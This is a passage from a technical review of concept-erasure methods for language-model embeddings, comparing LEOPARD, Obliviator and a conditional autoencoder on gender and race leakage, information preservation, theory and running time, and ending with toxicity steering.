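| Cascaded LEOPARD, r = 125 | 51.8% | 36.3% | 0.76 | 0.64 |

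All three groups were about equally hard to tell apart after FaRM, KRaM and cascaded LEOPARD, but cascaded LEOPARD preserved more of the neighbourhoods. It also agreed better with human ratings, although a difference of 0.06 is uncertain with only 196 pairs. Without the LEACE step, LEOPARD left more gender information than FaRM or KRaM and agreed less with the ratings.

On the balanced DIAL tweets, LEOPARD did worse than both other methods. The tweets are represented by 300-dimensional vectors from DeepMoji, a text encoder, after it was fine-tuned to recognise sentiment.

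| Eraser | Race accuracy (chance 50%) | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0% | 75.8% |
| FaRM | 53.7% | 73.9% |
| KRaM | 53.7% | 73.9% |
| LEOPARD, r = 15 | 56.8% | 67.4% |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, r = 75 | 73.3% | 73.5% |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, r = 15 | 57.2% | 70.2% |

Cascaded LEOPARD needed 75 dimensions to keep about as much sentiment accuracy as FaRM and KRaM, and race accuracy was then still 73.3%. With 15 dimensions, it left more race information and kept less sentiment information than they did. Applying LEACE first lowered sentiment accuracy to 66.9% for FaRM and 65.8% for KRaM, with almost no change in race accuracy.

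### Minimum description length

Saillenfest and Lemberger also report the minimum description length (MDL) of the concept labels, which is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors, using a probe's predicted probabilities as the code. A label takes almost no bits if the probe predicts it confidently and correctly, and many if the probe is confidently wrong. The usual procedure is to train the probe on a growing share of the data, so MDL also reflects how hard the concept is to learn. A higher value is supposed to indicate better erasure.

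By this measure, FaRM and KRaM removed more gender information from the biographies than LEOPARD did. Encoding the 100,000 gender labels took 237 kilobits after FaRM, 212 after KRaM and 192 after cascaded LEOPARD with r = 150, compared with 2.7 for the original vectors.

These figures are hard to interpret because sending the labels without any vectors takes only about 100 kilobits, or one bit per label. A code twice that long implies that the probe often made confident mistakes, probably because it had overfitted the data it had been trained on so far. So beyond 100 kilobits, a higher MDL does not necessarily mean that the vectors contain less gender information. After standard LEOPARD with r = 500, for example, MDL was 112 kilobits, but a probe still predicted gender with 93.4% accuracy.

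The word vectors show a similar problem. When Saillenfest and Lemberger reduced the rank of the cascaded projection from 50 to 25, MDL fell from 34.0 to 25.9 kilobits, which would normally indicate weaker erasure. But accuracy for male- and female-biased words stayed at chance, at 50.4% and 50.1%. MDL may have fallen because a probe with fewer inputs has less opportunity to overfit. In these experiments, accuracy is a better guide to leakage than MDL.

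### Choosing the rank

The rank r controls how much LEOPARD removes. On the biographies, reducing it from 250 to 150 in the cascaded version lowered gender accuracy by 3.8 points and profession accuracy by 4.6. Reducing it further to 50 lowered gender accuracy by only 1.8 points but profession accuracy by 11.4.

Saillenfest and Lemberger say that no single rank is best for every purpose. They suggest setting a limit on leakage and choosing the largest rank that meets it on validation data. On the biographies, limiting gender accuracy to 60% would allow a rank of about 250, and limiting it to 56% would allow a rank of about 150. Each candidate rank r requires its own training run because r determines the shape of U.

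A higher-rank projection does not always preserve more useful information. On the tweets, the cascaded version kept 72.8% sentiment accuracy with 25 dimensions but 70.8% with 40. With 25 dimensions, changing the batch size moved sentiment accuracy between 68.3% and 72.8%, while race accuracy varied by about two points. One would expect this from a loss that matches the class distributions but does not control what other information the projection keeps.

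### Does a projection preserve distances?

Saillenfest and Lemberger chose orthogonal projections partly because, they argue, these strictly preserve the local structure of the vectors, including the distances between them. In general this is not true. For any two vectors X and X′, Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖X − X′‖² = ‖P(X − X′)‖² + ‖(I − P)(X − X′)‖².

The first term on the right is the squared distance after erasure, and the second is the part that the projection deletes. Distances therefore stay the same only between vectors that do not differ in any deleted direction, and all other distances shrink.

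A projection can change which vectors are neighbours. Of the points (1, 0) and (0, 3), the first is closer to the origin. A projection that keeps only the horizontal coordinate moves the second point onto the origin, so it becomes the closer one. On the GloVe words, the neighbour overlap is 0.76, about halfway between random and perfect, so many neighbourhoods changed. This measure counts half the dataset as neighbours, so it shows little about each word's nearest neighbours.

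An orthogonal projection does not stretch or shrink the directions it keeps, and it removes the others completely, so no rescaling of Z can recover the deleted directions, whereas KRaM only compressed the unwanted direction in its two-dimensional test. However, deleting directions is not enough to remove the concept if the remaining directions also carry it.

### When the concept does not fit in a subspace

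LEOPARD assumes that all the information about a concept lies in a subspace, so that deleting the subspace removes the concept. This assumption is useful only if the subspace is small. On the biographies, the cascaded version with r = 600 deleted 168 of BERT's 768 dimensions, but a probe still predicted gender with 86.3% accuracy. LEOPARD had to delete 618 dimensions, about 80% of the space, to lower that accuracy to 55.9%. If gender does lie in a subspace of these vectors, that subspace is so large that it also contains much of the information about professions.

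In some cases, the only subspace that contains the concept is the whole space. Suppose two-dimensional vectors point in every direction with equal probability and have length 1 in class A and length 2 in class B. Projecting them onto any line leaves class A between −1 and +1 and spreads class B between −2 and +2. Two thirds of class B then lies outside the range of class A, so a probe can reach 83% accuracy if the classes are equally common. A projection must therefore delete both dimensions to erase the concept. A nonlinear eraser could remove the concept completely and preserve each vector's direction by dividing the vector by its length.

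Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute the weak results on tweets to the projection, which has to delete many dimensions to remove a concept that the model encodes nonlinearly. The matching criterion is that the class-conditional distributions are equal, and this does not require a projection. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* treats the projection's rank and orthogonality as part of how LEOPARD optimises the criterion, separate from the criterion itself. Saillenfest and Lemberger also propose combining the MMD loss with nonlinear erasers.

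## How does Obliviator drive HSIC towards zero in steps?

LEOPARD can only delete directions, so it works poorly when a concept is spread over most of the space. Obliviator, which Akbari and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025, reshapes the representation instead. It trains a series of small neural networks to lower HSIC between the representation and the concept. After training each network, it rebuilds the representation from kernel functions that have no covariance with the concept.

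### The nested problem

The aim is an encoder e whose output no pair of functions can link to the concept:

min over e, max over f and g: Cov(f(e(X)), g(S)), with ‖f‖ = ‖g‖ = 1.

For a given encoder, the inner maximum is the top singular value of the cross-covariance operator between S and e(X). Akbari and colleagues replace this maximum with HSIC. For a binary concept, HSIC is the square of the maximum, so the same encoder minimises both. For a concept with more values, the two measures can rank encoders differently, but they are zero for the same encoders.

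The outer minimum has no closed form because f acts through a kernel on the output of e, which is itself trained. Kernelised linear erasers such as kSAL avoid this difficulty by fixing the kernel features in advance. Akbari and colleagues instead train e by gradient descent.

The objective also rewards keeping information, which rules out a constant encoder. If task labels are available, the simplest version minimises HSIC(Z, S) − HSIC(Z, Y). Akbari and colleagues expected a single training run with these competing goals to end in a poor solution, so they divided the training into rounds. Round i trains a new encoder that turns X_i into Z_i, then converts Z_i into X_{i+1}, the input to the next round. The first input, X_1, is the original representation X.

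### The encoder's loss

The encoder in round i minimises

HSIC(Z_i, S) − α HSIC(Z_i, X_i) − β HSIC(Z_i, X) − γ HSIC(Z_i, Y).

The three subtracted terms reward dependence on the round's own input, on the original representation and on the task labels. Unsupervised erasure omits the last one. Akbari and colleagues used the same encoder weights for all three of their datasets:

| Erasure | α (round's input) | β (original representation) | γ (task labels) |
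|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.05 | 0.02 | 4 |
| Unsupervised | 0.1 | 0.05 | n/a |

Each term compares the kernel scores of Z_i with those of another variable, so the loss is a weighted sum of the similarities between pairs of erased vectors. Training pushes the two vectors in a pair to be less similar if the pair's weight is positive and more similar if it is negative.

Suppose the data contain equal numbers of men and women and of professors and nurses, with no correlation between gender and profession. With one-hot labels and linear label kernels, the gender term gives each same-gender pair a weight of +½ and each mixed pair −½. The profession term, with γ = 4, gives −2 to pairs in the same profession and +2 to the others. Leaving out the two small terms, the totals are:

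| Pair | Same profession | Different professions |
|---|---|---|
| Same gender | −1.5 | +2.5 |
| Different genders | −2.5 | +1.5 |

Training therefore draws the representations of all professors together, and pulls a male and a female professor together more strongly than two male professors. It also pushes professors away from nurses, most strongly from nurses of the same gender. This produces one cluster per profession, with the genders mixed inside it.

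Akbari and colleagues include the terms for X and X_i even when Y already describes the task, because HSIC combines many separate patterns of dependence into one number, and an optimiser that maximises only this total is likely to lose the weak ones. For example, if two patterns link Z to the professions with singular values of 0.5 and 0.1, they contribute 0.25 and 0.01 to HSIC. Losing the weaker one reduces the total by only about 4%, even if it is the only pattern that separates two of the professions.

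A pattern's weight depends on the variable used for comparison, so the same pattern can be more prominent when measured against X or X_i. These weights also change each round as the representation changes. Rewarding dependence on all three variables makes it more likely that at least one of the terms preserves a given pattern. Without task labels, only the terms for X and X_i remain, and they reward preserving everything in the vectors, whether or not it is relevant to the task.

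These two terms also work partly against erasure. The original vectors contain the concept, so an encoder can raise HSIC(Z_i, X) by keeping it. This may be why the weights are so small. When Akbari and colleagues raised α and β together on the biographies, very large values slightly worsened the trade-off and made erasure take more rounds.

The task term causes a similar conflict if Y correlates with S. Suppose 80% of the professors are men and 80% of the nurses are women, with the two professions equally common. For a representation that contains only the profession, HSIC with gender is 0.36 times HSIC with profession. Moving the professions further apart therefore adds 0.36 to the penalty for every 4 it adds to the reward, so the encoder's loss keeps falling even though a probe can predict gender from this representation with 80% accuracy. With these weights, minimising the encoder's loss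 does not lead to independence, so the other half of each round has to help bring it about.

### An eigenvalue problem between encoders

After training an encoder, Obliviator looks for functions f of its output Z_i that carry as much useful information as possible. It maximises

Cov(f(Z_i), g₁(X_i))² + β′ Cov(f(Z_i), g₂(X))² + γ′ Cov(f(Z_i), g₃(Y))²

over unit-norm functions f, g₁, g₂ and g₃, on the condition that

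Cov(f(Z_i), g(S)) = 0 for every function g.

The search is meant to make the useful information easier for the next encoder to find. Without the condition, it could select functions that reveal the concept and undo the encoder's work.

Random Fourier features turn this into ordinary matrix algebra. They describe each vector in Z_i by 1,500 numbers, and f is a weighted sum of those numbers with a weight vector w. Let C_X be the matrix of covariances between the features of X and those of Z_i, and define C_{X_i}, C_Y and C_S in the same way. For a fixed w, the best unit-norm g₂ has a covariance of ‖C_X w‖ with f. The same holds for the other terms, so the objective becomes wᵀAw, with

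A = C_{X_i}ᵀC_{X_i} + β′ C_XᵀC_X + γ′ C_YᵀC_Y.

The condition becomes C_S w = 0. For binary gender, this is one linear equation in 1,500 unknowns, so it rules out only one direction. If the columns of Q are an orthonormal basis for the remaining 1,499 dimensions, every allowed w equals Qv for some v, and the best v are the eigenvectors of QᵀAQ with the largest eigenvalues.

Each eigenvector defines one function. The top one has the highest objective value, and each later one has the highest value among those orthogonal to its predecessors. Obliviator divides the eigenvalues by the largest and keeps the eigenvectors above a threshold, which is 0.0001 for the BERT biographies and 0.00005 for the tweets. If m functions pass, the next input is

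X_{i+1} = (f₁(Z_i), …, f_m(Z_i)),

so each biography is now a list of m numbers.

Every coordinate of X_{i+1} has zero covariance with the concept on the training data, which is the condition for linear guardedness. The eigenvalue step alone offers no more protection than that, for the same reason as kSAL. In the −1, 0, +1 example, any allowed function maps the three points to evenly spaced values again. The next encoder has to remove the remaining nonlinear signal.

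### One round on the biographies

The first round of unsupervised erasure on frozen BERT vectors goes as follows.

1. The input X_1 is the set of original vectors, with 768 numbers and a gender label for each biography. Because X_1 and X are the same at this point, the two preservation terms merge into one.
2. A new encoder with one hidden layer of 256 units trains for 30 updates, each using the whole training set. Every update normalises the output vectors, computes their random features, estimates the HSIC terms and adjusts the encoder's weights.
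3. The trained encoder computes Z_1 for every biography.
4. The eigenvalue problem yields the functions of Z_1 that covary most with the original vectors but not with gender. Their values form X_2.
5. New probes measure how well the representation predicts gender and profession. The two accuracies give one point on the trade-off curve.

If gender can still be predicted with accuracy clearly above chance, X_2 becomes the input to another new encoder. Each round adds an encoder and a set of functions, so erasing gender from a new biography requires applying all of them in order.

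With too few updates per round, the encoder may not learn to pass on the useful information, although Akbari and colleagues found that 10 to 15 were usually enough. They note that even a random projection of a language model's vectors can keep most of the task information. One can also train the encoder without the gender term before erasure begins. But too much of this pretraining can make the representation so irregular that smooth witness functions no longer detect the gender information in it.

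### Comparison with earlier erasers

Akbari and colleagues compared Obliviator with INLP, kSAL, FaRM and KRaM. On fine-tuned BERT, whose weights had been adjusted to the task, they also included Adversarial Scrubbing, which trains an encoder against a network that tries to predict the concept. For the earlier eraser that brought probes closest to chance, the table shows how far above chance the most accurate probe remained.

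| BERT vectors | DIAL-Mention | DIAL-Sentiment | Bias in Bios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, supervised erasure | 12 points | 13 points | 14 points |
| Frozen, unsupervised erasure | 12 points | 9 points | 8 points |

Obliviator brought probe accuracy close to chance in all six cases. It kept more task accuracy than each earlier method at every level of leakage that method reached. The comparison did not include LEOPARD.

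The paper's fairness results also show how close Obliviator came to independence. For frozen BERT vectors of biographies, a classifier's rates of predicting each profession for men and for women differed by an average of 0.0204 before Obliviator and 0.0147 after it. Independence would require a difference of zero. Over 28 professions, the remaining differences add up to 0.41. Given the dataset's shares of men and women, someone who saw only the predicted professions could therefore guess gender correctly at least 56.5% of the time, against a chance level of 53.7%.

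This is much less leakage than the earlier methods left, but it is still not independence. On DIAL-Mention, the same measure fell from 0.219 to 0.006, far closer to the value independence requires.

### Training in a single step

To test whether the rounds were necessary, Akbari and colleagues trained an encoder on the biographies with the same loss but in a single round, without the eigenvalue step. They tried encoders with one and four hidden layers, and measured gender and profession accuracy every 30 updates. Both accuracies fell at first, then levelled off and fluctuated before gender accuracy reached chance. They label these results "Suboptimal" and "Oscillatory" in their conference slides.

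The four-layer encoder also failed, so a lack of capacity is probably not the only problem. But the experiment removed the repeated rounds and the eigenvalue step together, so it does not show how much each contributes.

Rounds could help partly because one of the two preservation terms in the loss changes after the first round. In a single step, both terms compare Z with the original vectors, which contain all the gender information. From the second round on, one term instead uses X_i, from which earlier rounds have already removed some of that information, so preserving X_i conflicts less with erasing gender. In the published settings, this term has at least twice the weight of the term for the original vectors.

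### The last few points take most of the time

Akbari and colleagues also timed each stage of erasure. These are the times for frozen BERT vectors of biographies on one Nvidia RTX A6000 graphics processor:

| Fall in gender accuracy | Unsupervised | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| 99.4% to 70% | 22 s | 27 s |
| 70% to 65% | 27 s | 72 s |
| 65% to 60% | 108 s | 154 s |
| 60% to chance | 324 s | 488 s |
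| Whole run | 483 s | 750 s |

In the unsupervised run, the first 29 points took less than 5% of the time, and the last six took two thirds. An encoder update took 0.177 seconds, and solving an eigenvalue problem took 0.172 seconds. At 30 updates per round, the full run would take about 88 rounds, 59 of them in the final stage.

The final stage was even longer in other settings. On DIAL-Mention, going from 60% to chance took 1,293 of the 1,542 seconds in the run without task labels. On fine-tuned BERT vectors of biographies, going from 63% to chance took 93 of the supervised run's 98 minutes.

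Akbari and colleagues describe the information remaining at this point as more entangled with the task. The penalty itself probably contributes too, because the slope of HSIC shrinks to zero near independence while the preservation terms still pull in other directions. A user who can accept 60% gender accuracy could stop there and save most of the computing time.

The total is not unusually high for a nonlinear eraser. On the same dataset, FaRM took between 330 and 535 seconds and KRaM took between 2,290 and 3,279 seconds, depending on the batch size.

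Other researchers' timings vary widely because they ran the method differently. Simai and colleagues measured roughly 1,506 seconds for 15 rounds, or about 100 seconds per round, on frozen BERT vectors of biographies. Their rounds were fewer but much longer than those in the original paper, even though they used a newer processor, the Nvidia H200. Training the encoders, in batches of 16,384, took almost 90% of the time.

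At the other extreme, *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026), which introduces a competing eraser, reports that Obliviator took 20 to 24 seconds with only 7,200 training examples and a still newer processor.

### No guarantee for the trained encoder

Training is not guaranteed to bring HSIC to zero, because the encoder's loss is not convex and gradient descent can stop at a poor solution. Akbari and colleagues acknowledge this and describe a closed-form guarantee for optimal nonlinear erasure as an open problem. But they argue that closed-form HSIC estimates and the eigenvalue step make the optimisation more stable, and they report that Obliviator approached chance accuracy in all their main experiments.

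That answer rests on experiments, so its reliability is limited by the strength of the probes they used. The objection also applies to other trained nonlinear erasers. Simai and colleagues prove what their method achieves under ideal conditions, but they state that the proof does not show that training will reach those conditions.

### Many settings to choose

The user of supervised Obliviator has to choose three weights in the encoder's loss, two in the eigenvalue problem, a threshold for keeping functions, the kernel bandwidth and the number of updates per round. A poor choice could leave the concept in place or remove too much other information.

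The published settings suggest this is manageable. Supervised erasure used the same five weights for the biographies and both tweet datasets, and only the threshold differed. In unsupervised erasure, one eigenvalue weight also changed, from 0.5 for the biographies to 0.2 for the tweets. For vectors from two larger language models, Akbari and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.00001 and kept the other settings.

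In their sensitivity tests, they varied the bandwidth, and varied α and β together, both on BERT vectors of biographies. They did not vary the weights in the eigenvalue problem or the task weight γ, which in supervised erasure is at least 80 times as large as the other encoder weights. Simai and colleagues raise a more basic objection to the preservation terms, that a high HSIC between Z and X does not ensure that Z keeps the most information about X.

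### An output of a different size

Obliviator's output has one coordinate for each function that passes the threshold, so the number of coordinates can change from one round to the next. At one stage of erasure on fine-tuned BERT vectors of biographies, only three functions remained, so each biography was represented by three numbers instead of 768. Gender accuracy at that stage was about 60%, and profession accuracy was about 85%.

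This makes no difference to someone who trains a new classifier on the erased vectors, since a classifier can be built for inputs of any fixed length. But some researchers want to put the erased vector back into the language model to see how its behaviour changes. Avitan and colleagues object that Obliviator's output cannot be used this way as it stands, because the model's next layer accepts only vectors of the original size. Their example is activation patching, in which researchers replace a vector inside a running model with an edited one. *MUtE* (2026), another paper on concept erasure, avoids the problem by considering only erasure functions that preserve the number of dimensions.

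LEOPARD also keeps only some directions, but it expresses the result in the original 768 coordinates, so its output fits back into BERT. For Obliviator, one could train a decoder to turn Z into a vector of the original size. If the decoder receives only Z, it cannot restore a concept that Z does not contain. But vectors decoded from three numbers could differ greatly from any that the language model normally computes. A change in the model's behaviour might then come from the unfamiliar input rather than from the missing concept.

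## Does rebuilding the input preserve more than a kernel utility term?

Obliviator protects useful information by rewarding high HSIC between the erased vector and the original one. In October 2026, Simai and colleagues proposed instead having a second network rebuild the original vector from the erased vector and the concept label, and counting any error as lost information. They argue that this error, unlike HSIC, tracks how much information survives erasure.

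### The conditional autoencoder

The method trains two small networks together. The encoder e turns a vector X into Z = e(X), a code of 512 numbers. The decoder d receives Z and the concept value S and outputs an estimate of X. Training minimises

average ‖X − d(Z, S)‖² + λ · HSIC(Z, S).

The loss uses no task labels, so the erasure is unsupervised. A user can erase gender from a new biography's representation with only the encoder, without knowing the person's gender.

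The decoder receives S separately, as in Louizos and colleagues' autoencoder, so that Z can omit it. Without S, the reconstruction term would conflict with the dependence penalty, because the decoder could rebuild a woman's vector accurately only if Z encoded her gender.

*Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (2018) later combined such a decoder with a penalty on the mutual information between Z and S. So Simai and colleagues do not present the mechanism as new, but contribute an analysis of what it achieves for concept erasure.

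### Why better reconstruction means more information

The mutual information I(X; Z) is the number of bits that Z contains about X. Because the encoder computes Z from X alone, someone who knows X learns nothing more about Z from S. Therefore

I(X; Z) = I(X, S; Z) = I(S; Z) + I(X; Z | S).

If Z is independent of S, then I(S; Z) is zero. Writing out the other term gives

I(X; Z) = H(X | S) − H(X | Z, S),

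where H(X | S) is the uncertainty about X for someone who knows S. No eraser can change H(X | S), which depends only on the data. To keep as much information as possible, an eraser must therefore make H(X | Z, S) small, and this is the uncertainty that remains when the decoder rebuilds X from Z and S.

Suppose there are only four equally common vectors, representing a male professor, a female professor, a male nurse and a female nurse. Given the gender, one bit of uncertainty about the vector remains. A constant Z doesn't reduce that uncertainty, so it keeps no information. If Z encodes the profession, the decoder can identify the vector exactly from Z and the gender, so Z keeps one bit.

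Squared error is only a proxy for this uncertainty. For continuous vectors with d coordinates and an average squared error of ε, the conditional entropy is at most (d/2) log(2πeε/d), so reducing the error lowers this bound. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (2021) reports that a similar conditional decoder can be hard to train and that such decoders almost always need either a complex model or the assumption that the features are independent given Z. Squared error corresponds to the independence assumption.

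### Why a high HSIC does not ensure this

Simai and colleagues' rescaling argument applies here too. Shrinking Z lowers its HSIC with X but leaves the mutual information unchanged, so two codes can have the same HSIC with X even if one contains more information about X.

The normalisation that Akbari and colleagues use in Obliviator prevents uniform shrinking. But Simai and colleagues point out that it does not give all directions equal variance, so maximising HSIC can still favour the patterns the kernel weights most.

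A small example shows that reconstruction can preserve more than an HSIC reward. Let X take the values (±3, ±1) with equal probability, and let Z have length 1. If Z is (±1, 0) and records only the sign of the first coordinate, HSIC with linear kernels is 3² = 9. If Z is (±1, ±1)/√2 and records both signs, HSIC is only 9/2 + 1/2 = 5. The HSIC reward is therefore higher when Z keeps one bit than when it keeps two. Gaussian kernels with median bandwidths give the same ranking, 0.038 against 0.034. Reconstruction reverses the ranking, because the squared error is 1 when the second coordinate is lost and 0 when Z keeps both signs.

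Other forms of HSIC can avoid this problem. *Self-Supervised Learning with Kernel Dependence Maximization* (2021), which uses HSIC as a training goal, describes earlier work that divided the HSIC between two variables by the square root of each variable's HSIC with itself. In the example, dividing by √HSIC(Z, Z) moves the optimum to a Z that records both signs, with nine times as much variance in the first coordinate as in the second. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that suitably normalised versions of HSIC can have the same optimum as mutual information under additional conditions.

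Reconstruction error also favours directions with high variance. In the example, losing the first coordinate would add 9 to the error, while losing the second would add only 1. If the penalty or the size of the code prevents the encoder from keeping both, it will tend to drop the second, even if that coordinate predicts the profession.

### What the theorem guarantees

Simai and colleagues assume that an unknown function f produces the vector X from the concept S and a hidden factor T, so that X = f(T, S). T contains everything in X except the concept, and is independent of S. The function is injective, meaning that different combinations of T and S never produce the same vector. They also assume that the variables are discrete, so that ordinary entropy applies.

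Under these assumptions, if the decoder rebuilds X exactly and Z is independent of S, then

I(X; Z) = H(X | S) = H(T).

No other deterministic function of X that is independent of S contains more information about X. This follows from the identity above because exact reconstruction makes H(X | Z, S) zero. Within each class, f is a one-to-one relabelling of T, so H(X | S) equals H(T).

The result builds on a lemma by Shaham, Katz and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of Single Independent Latent Variable*. In one application, they separated a fetal heartbeat from a recording that also contains the mother's, using a recording of the mother alone as the known factor. They enforced independence with an adversarial network and mentioned HSIC as an alternative.

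*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) had already derived the upper limit H(X | S) for finite sets of vectors, and notes that an eraser cannot reach it on some datasets. For example, suppose women's vectors take two equally likely values and men's take three. Exact reconstruction requires Z to take two values among women and three among men, so Z cannot have the same distribution in both groups. Assuming the hidden factor exists removes this obstacle, because each class is then a relabelled copy of the same distribution.

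Real biographies do not meet this assumption exactly, since men and women tend to hold different jobs. Reconstruction and independence then conflict, and λ sets the trade-off between them. When Simai and colleagues steadily increased the dependence between T and S in a simulation, they found that the entangled information was lost gradually.

*Null-sampling for Interpretable and Fair Representations* (2020) describes a related problem, which is that a binary label may give the decoder too little information if the concept affects the input in a complicated way. The encoder then has to put information about the concept into Z to keep the reconstruction error low. A gender label, for example, does not specify which of many gendered details a biography contains.

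Simai and colleagues prove a bound for imperfect reconstruction. Suppose that, for a fixed concept value, changing X by a distance r changes the T recovered from X by at most L·r. If the average squared reconstruction error is at most ε, one can recover T from Z and S with an average squared error of at most L²ε.

If T has finitely many values at least Δ apart, choosing the nearest value is wrong with probability at most 4L²ε/Δ². For 28 equally likely values with Δ = 1, L = 1 and ε = 0.01, this error probability is at most 4%. Fano's inequality, which converts error probabilities into entropy, then implies that Z loses at most 0.43 of the 4.81 bits in T. With L = 5, the bound on the error probability is 100%, which is uninformative.

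This second bound says nothing about erasure. An encoder that simply copies X satisfies it perfectly while leaving the concept in place.

The theorem describes ideal solutions and does not show that training reaches them, as Simai and colleagues acknowledge. Their independence tests on held-out codes still detected some dependence when the samples were large.

### Maximum information can still be useless

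Even an ideal solution may not help predict professions. In the example with four equally common vectors, let Z be 1 for male professors and female nurses and 0 for the other two. Half the men and half the women receive a 1, so Z is independent of gender. A decoder that is given the gender can recover the profession from Z, so reconstruction is perfect and Z keeps the maximum of one bit. But half the professors and half the nurses also receive a 1, so Z alone predicts the profession no better than chance.

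Mutual information measures how much information a representation carries, regardless of how easily a classifier can use it. *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (2019) tested invertible image encoders, which lose no information, and found some whose outputs gave a linear classifier much lower accuracy than the raw pixels did. Whether reconstruction preserves utility therefore needs to be tested in experiments as well as studied in theory.

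### How the penalty weight and training length matter

Simai and colleagues varied λ and the number of epochs (passes over the training data) on BERT vectors of biographies. With λ between 0.1 and 0.5, a probe predicted profession with 76% to 77% accuracy. At λ = 5, accuracy was 72.29% for profession and 54.67% for gender, where chance is 53.7%. Larger values of λ removed little more gender information.

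Training longer had a similar effect to raising the weight. Between 200 and 500 epochs, gender accuracy fell from 60.36% to 54.67% and profession accuracy from 76.32% to 72.29%. The longest run erased the most, so these results do not show when further training would stop helping.

Simai and colleagues report that Obliviator kept less profession accuracy at similar leakage, which agrees with their argument about HSIC. But Obliviator also trains many encoders in sequence and selects kernel functions between them, while the autoencoder trains one encoder for hundreds of epochs. A direct test of the preservation term would have to change only that term.

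### Running time

Simai and colleagues timed the autoencoder and Obliviator on an Nvidia H200 with the same batch size and encoder. The table gives the time for a full run, calculated from their timings, with 500 epochs for the autoencoder and 15 rounds for Obliviator. The language models LLaMA-3.2-1B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B have vectors with 2,048 and 4,096 coordinates, respectively.

| Vectors and dataset | Autoencoder | Obliviator, unsupervised | Obliviator, supervised |
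|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, biographies | 549 s | 1,506 s | 1,001 s |
| BERT, DIAL-Mention | 368 s | 1,023 s | 630 s |
| LLaMA, biographies | 825 s | 2,160 s | 1,296 s |
| DeepSeek, biographies | 1,274 s | 2,499 s | 1,284 s |
| DeepSeek, DIAL-Sentiment | 847 s | 1,559 s | 770 s |

In the paper's timings, supervised Obliviator takes about 77 seconds less than the autoencoder on DeepSeek vectors of DIAL-Sentiment, which contradicts the paper's claim that the autoencoder is faster in every configuration. The two are practically equal on DeepSeek biographies. The autoencoder is 1.8 to 2.8 times as fast as unsupervised Obliviator.

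The advantage also depends on how one runs Obliviator. In Akbari and colleagues' own unsupervised runs, on an older processor, Obliviator took less time than the autoencoder on BERT biographies (483 seconds) but far more on DIAL-Mention (1,542 seconds).

One Obliviator run produces a full trade-off curve, because each round adds a point, while the autoencoder needs a separate run for each λ. Training with the four values of λ on Simai and colleagues' curve for BERT biographies would take about 2,200 seconds at 500 epochs each. But the autoencoder uses less memory, 5.15 gigabytes to Obliviator's 8.18, because it does not store random features of the variables that Obliviator tries to preserve.

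### Converting a concept

The decoder can also change a concept instead of only removing it. To convert a woman's vector, one computes Z and then decodes it with the label for a man:

X′ = d(e(X), male).

If Z contains everything except gender, the result should be the vector that the same biography would have had with a male subject.

Perfect reconstruction and independence do not guarantee such a conversion. In the example where Z is 1 for male professors and female nurses, decoding a male professor's Z with gender set to female gives a female nurse. Simai and colleagues exclude this by assuming that no rearrangement of T's values leaves its distribution unchanged. If 60% of each gender were professors, for example, the same Z would be 1 for 60% of men and 40% of women, so it would depend on gender.

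They call the assumption mild, which is reasonable for a discrete factor whose values all have different probabilities. A continuous factor never satisfies it, because exchanging the values at opposite quantiles, such as the 10th and 90th percentiles, leaves the distribution unchanged. In practice, trained networks' bias toward simpler maps may prevent such exchanges, but the theorem does not establish this.

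On BERT biographies, a gender classifier trained on the original vectors assigned the target gender to 99.92% of women's vectors that the autoencoder converted to male and 99.45% of men's vectors that it converted to female. But the test is easy, since shifting women's vectors by the difference between the class means succeeded 99.97% of the time. A profession classifier trained on the original vectors was 78.18% accurate after this shift and 78.20% accurate after the autoencoder.

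The erasure probes may have missed some of the information in Z. After Simai and colleagues converted every biography to male, a newly trained classifier predicted profession from the converted vectors with 79.96% accuracy. Those vectors depend only on Z, because the decoder was always given the same gender, so they cannot contain more information about profession than Z does. Yet at λ = 5 the probe on Z reached only 72.29%. The conversion experiment may have used an encoder with a weaker penalty. Otherwise, the probe on Z missed information that became easier to use after decoding, and it could have missed gender information in the same way.

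### Another route to conversion

*MUtE* offered conversion a month before Simai and colleagues described it as something no earlier erasure method provides. MUtE rotates all vectors, then replaces each coordinate with the normal quantile that matches its rank within the vector's predicted class. Repeating these steps moves every class towards the same normal distribution, and reversing them with another class's ranks converts the vector. *MUtE* notes that infinitely many erasers would be equally good in theory, and its procedure chooses among them by favouring conversions close to a plain shift between class centres. For affine maps, *MidSteer* similarly connects LEACE with switching from one concept to another.

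*MUtE* tests conversion on 628 short biographies, using a separate model to turn the converted vectors back into text. With its method, 85% of the gendered words in the resulting texts matched the target gender, compared with 65% for the mean-and-covariance map of Singh and colleagues and 46% for a shift between class means. But MUtE's texts overlapped less with reference texts in which only the gendered words had changed, scoring 33 on BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, against about 60 for the other two methods.

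The paper's explanation, that methods score higher when they barely change the text, accounts for only part of the difference. When the same text model decoded the vectors of the reference texts, it got 98% of the gendered words right with a BLEU score of 79, so changing the gender completely does not require changing much of the wording. In one of MUtE's converted biographies, the pronouns changed, but so did a college's location, from Pennsylvania to South Carolina.

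### Steering generated text

Simai and colleagues also used conversion to make the language model Qwen2.5-7B produce less toxic text. They trained an autoencoder on the model's final-layer vectors for prompts labelled toxic or non-toxic. On 1,000 held-out prompts, they converted the final-layer vector before the model chose each token (a word or part of a word). They chose the final layer because later layers can partly undo a change made in an earlier one.

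Replacing the whole vector with its converted version produced unusable text. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the unmodified model, rose from 3.44 to 2,807. Decoding with the original label caused similar damage, even though it left the concept unchanged. The damage therefore came from reconstruction error, not from converting toxic to non-toxic. A small error can change which token the model chooses, and every later token then builds on that choice.

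A larger code reduced the damage. With 2,048 numbers instead of 512, and training on the last four positions of each prompt, perplexity was 10.9. Average toxicity fell from 0.163 to 0.050, but only to 0.145 when the same autoencoder decoded with the original label.

The remedy that Simai and colleagues adopted keeps the original vector and adds only the difference that the concept label makes:

X′ = X + β[d(Z, s′) − d(Z, s)],

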